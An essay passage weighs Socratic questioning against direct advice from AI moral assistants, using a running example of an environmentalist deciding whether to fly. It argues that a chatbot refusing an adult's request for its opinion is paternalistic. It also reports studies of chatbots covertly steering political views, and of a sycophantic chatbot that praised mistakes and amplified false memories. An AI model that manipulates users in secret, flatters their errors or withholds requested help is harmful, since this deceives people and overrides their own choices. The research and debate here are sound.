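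Another weakness of current models' verdicts, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), is that they can change with how someone tells the story or asks for the verdict, even when the underlying conflict stays the same. The environmentalist might get a different answer if she began with her mother's birthday than if she began with the emissions.

A more modest system would advise her according to her own values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start with everyday choices. A shopper who cares about animal welfare may not have time in the supermarket to find out which eggs are genuinely free-range, but software could check and tell them. To decide about the flight, the environmentalist would tell the advisor how much weight she gives to the climate and to her family. It would then rank the plane, the train and perhaps one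 long visit instead of two short ones by how well they fit her values. Built-in moral filters would stop it from recommending acts such as theft or killing.

This advisor might also ask questions, mostly to clarify her values. Lara and Deckers object that she could accept the result without understanding how it followed from what she had said. She would have had little reason to question her values, and if the system broke down, her next decision might be no better than before she used it.

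Giubilini and Savulescu offer the partial reply that surprising advice can make people think again. If an advisor told a committed utilitarian to give half his income to charity, he might settle on a third, or decide that he was not a utilitarian after all. But this works only when the advice is unwelcome. If an environmentalist secretly hoped to fly and the advisor approved, he would probably book the ticket without thinking further.

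Suppose a woman asks whether she should fly to visit her parents. A Socratic assistant would begin by asking what she was inclined to do. If she said she should stay at home because flying is selfish, the assistant might ask what she means by "selfish", since the visit would also please her parents, and whether she applies the same rule to flights for work. It might also tell her the emissions from taking the train. She could decide to take the train, fly less often or stay at home, and the assistant would not recommend any of these over the others.

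Giubilini and colleagues think that all these designs, including the one that Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed themselves, mistakenly treat a person's values as fixed, when people often discover or change them by making choices. Their alternative, which doesn't exist yet, is a language model trained on a person's own writing and records of their behaviour. It might point out that the environmentalist regretted missing the last two family gatherings. That could be very useful, but past behaviour is ambiguous. If she used to fly home every month, she may have cared a lot about her family, or she may not yet have thought about the climate.

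### Questions that push

Someone could ask the environmentalist, "How will you explain this flight to your grandchildren?" or "How will you explain your absence to your mother?" The two questions would probably push her in opposite directions, though neither tells her what to do. Rossi warns that people may not notice this kind of steering. The warning applies particularly to moral questions, because the user has no answer key to check the conclusion against.

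The clearest experiment on leading questions from AI concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One group used an online survey, another a chatbot that read out a script, and the third a chatbot that also commented on their answers. One of the misleading questions was whether there had been a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

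| Group | False memories on the misleading items | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot is the best test of questions alone. At first, its group had more than twice as many false memories as the control group. The survey had a similar effect, and the difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could easily be due to chance, so the wording of the questions probably mattered more than the chatbot. Chan and colleagues instructed the last chatbot to agree with people's answers as well as ask questions, so it praised their mistakes and added false details. A week later, the gap between the scripted chatbot's group and the control group had halved, because the control group's memories had become less accurate too.

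People may resist influence on their moral views more than on their memory of a car. Research on political persuasion is closer to the case of a moral assistant, and it gives some reason to think that questions are a fairly weak way to influence someone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which AI models tried to change participants' opinions on political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Models told to use "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the other person's views before arguing, moved opinions less than those told simply to be persuasive.

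A company that wanted to change people's minds would therefore do better to give them many facts than to ask them questions. But a Socratic moral assistant would supply facts too, and could choose which ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

Steering over a longer period may be less effective than people fear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot platform with 3,160 users. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' positions on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Their views shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but this chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic to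 come up, whereas every conversation with a moral assistant would be about the user's values.

Warnings might help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them. On a 100-point scale, people who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people who did not see them moved 15.3 points. A similar interface could point out that a question assumes flying is selfish. Bias would be harder for it to detect if every question was fair but the assistant asked questions only when the environmentalist leaned towards going.

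Lara and Deckers want to prevent this by programming the assistant not to favour any moral theory. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, doubt that neutrality is desirable. They argue that Socrates had a point of view and that a bland questioner would be a poor substitute. They prefer several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that argue with the user and with one another. A Confucian mentor might remind the environmentalist of her duties to her parents, while a Stoic one might ask which consequences of the flight she can control. This makes the steering visible and gives her some protection against any single view, although someone still has to choose the mentors.

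Standards of good reasoning may not be neutral. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that an emphasis on logical rigour favours the theory that moral judgements are true or false, and leaves too little room for emotion. Volkman and Gabriels describe experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a taboo act that seemed to harm no one. Many couldn't explain why, but still didn't change their minds. An assistant that kept asking "Why?" might make such people feel they had lost the argument, even though failing to find a reason doesn't prove a judgement wrong.

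Drawing attention to common opinion and the law can also favour the status quo. Volkman and Gabriels mention Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. An assistant that asked whether she realised her refusal was illegal would not have helped her.

Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to be more persuasive than human advisers, because people believe machines lack human weaknesses. They count this as an advantage, but the same trust would also make slanted questions more persuasive.

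### Refusing an adult for their own good

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A teacher who won't solve an equation for a 13-year-old has some authority to refuse, and the student is there to learn. An adult who asks a chatbot whether to take a flight hasn't asked for a lesson in ethics. If the chatbot could give an opinion but refuses on the grounds that she should work it out herself, it treats her a little like a child.

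One reply is that no one is withholding anything, because only she can decide how much her family matters to her. This is partly right, but most moral questions also have parts that someone else can answer. Here, those include the flight's emissions and the price of the train. Withholding these facts would be hard to justify, and the Socratic assistant would share them. It could also give her the best arguments on both sides. The remaining dispute is whether it should give its own opinion if she asks.

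Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that moral advice should get people to see things for themselves. Suppose Sonja and Rahij are thinking of going for a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then has to trust him, or he can point to the window. The difference hardly matters for rain, but Landes and colleagues think it matters a lot for moral questions, because people who understand why something is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases. They also consider moral skills valuable in themselves, so losing them would be worse than forgetting how to read a map.

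A questioner can also be useful without being right. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper, and the joke makes her realise that she has. A language model's question could similarly help someone even if the model had misunderstood the problem, whereas bad advice helps only if the person notices it is bad.

There is some evidence that people follow moral advice without giving much weight to the reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people judged whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and ChatGPT's advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of this dilemma and then read an AI's argument for the opposite view. In one version 32% reversed their judgement,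 and in the other 37% did. No group read arguments from a person, so the experiment can't show that people defer to AI more readily than to other people. Changing one's mind is also sometimes the right response to a good argument.

These experiments support caution about giving opinions, but they don't show that advice makes people worse at moral reasoning. Lara and Deckers did not test whether their assistant would make people better at it. Such a test would be difficult because there is no agreed list of right answers. Volkman and Gabriels suggest judging users like philosophy students, by how clearly, convincingly and sensitively they take part in a discussion. Researchers could give one group a Socratic assistant and another group advice with reasons for several months, then use this standard to compare how the two groups discuss a new dilemma without help.

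Without such evidence, the argument that refusing to give an opinion protects people's abilities is fairly weak. An adult can ask for an opinion without giving up her own judgement. If the environmentalist asked two friends, her sister and a chatbot what they would do, she would still decide for herself.

Another reply is that she can ask a different chatbot. This makes a refusal much less serious than a law that stopped her from flying. It also makes the refusal less useful, because people can get their answer from the other chatbot, as some students in the programming study did when their assistant only asked questions.

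How an assistant refuses matters too. It could say that it won't choose for her, give her the facts and the arguments, and offer to help her think. She would then know not to expect a decision from it and could go elsewhere. If it instead replied to every request with another question, it would waste her time, and she might not realise that it was never going to answer. Rossi thinks that users should always be free to disagree or to end the questioning.

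### Who can afford the questions

Questions take time, and Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor for people who lack the time and information to act on values they already hold. A parent shopping with tired children doesn't want to discuss the meaning of "free-range". The advisor can find out which eggs meet the parent's standard, and a Socratic conversation would add little.

Landes and colleagues, who favour Socratic assistants, acknowledge that people's patience, knowledge and abilities limit what they can learn by seeing for themselves. People who are used to arguing about ethics may get more out of a moral assistant, just as the stronger students in Sierra Leone gained more from Gemini. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could still answer a question about fairness if the assistant asked it in ordinary language.

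Lara and Deckers's assistant could make the inequality worse by monitoring people's physical state. It would warn users who were short of sleep or had not eaten for a while that this was a bad time to make an important decision. That is good advice for someone who can wait until morning, but a nurse who works nights and has to decide this week whether her father should move into a care home might get the same warning every time she sat down to think about it.

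An assistant can reduce these burdens by doing the research itself and asking only one or two questions that matter. It can't remove them entirely, and Volkman and Gabriels don't want it to, because they think "the proper role of the philosopher is to make things harder". This may suit someone who wants to become wiser over many years, but it is less suitable for someone who has to book a flight before the fare goes up.

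Giving advice and asking questions seem to suit different decisions. When people know what they value and lack information, advice is quicker and takes away little of their independence. When someone's values conflict, as the environmentalist's do, an assistant that bases its advice on them has to assume a ranking she may not have settled on yet, and questions could help her find one. She may not know in advance which situation she is in, so a good assistant would let her switch between advice and questions.

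### A setting or a default

Some general chatbots have a separate mode for people who want to work something out themselves, such as ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. Everyone else can use the ordinary chatbot. An adult who turns on one of these modes has asked for questions, so it isn't paternalistic to ask them.

The choice is only meaningful if the mode works as described. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the first version ran on custom instructions to the model. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes because it could change the instructions quickly in response to feedback. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked best. That training could make the mode more reliable without making questions the default.

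People who would benefit from optional modes may never turn them on. Fischer and colleagues, who designed the questions for back specialists, cite a 2026 Anthropic study that identified a "disempowerment potential" in language models. They describe this as a tendency for people to adopt the beliefs embedded in the model. Someone who has gradually started to do this may not see it as a problem, and so may have no reason to look for a mode that would challenge them.

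Questioning by default would reach these people, but it would also annoy many others who had only asked for information. It could also backfire, because people might check a chatbot's moral advice less carefully if it first asked about their values, as they did with the recommendations for flats and trips.

A less demanding default would be to answer first, then ask one question the user could ignore. The chatbot could give the environmentalist the emissions and the alternatives, add an opinion if she wanted one, and then ask which choice she would be more likely to regret. This would probably teach her less than working through the problem from the beginning, but it would respect her request, and the question would take only a few seconds to read.

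Most people keep the default setting, as most of Maryland's instructors did, so whoever sets it decides for them. Turning on questions for everyone, as the researchers did in Sierra Leone, is easier to defend in a school than in an app for adults, because schools already decide how children spend their lessons.

Even people who choose to be questioned may change their minds. A student who turns on study mode on Sunday can turn it off the night before Friday's exam. Being able to turn it off makes study mode hard to call paternalistic, but it also means the mode offers little protection against a moment of impatience. The student could instead ask for a version that stays locked until after the exam. That version would refuse to give them answers the night before, but only because they had asked it to.
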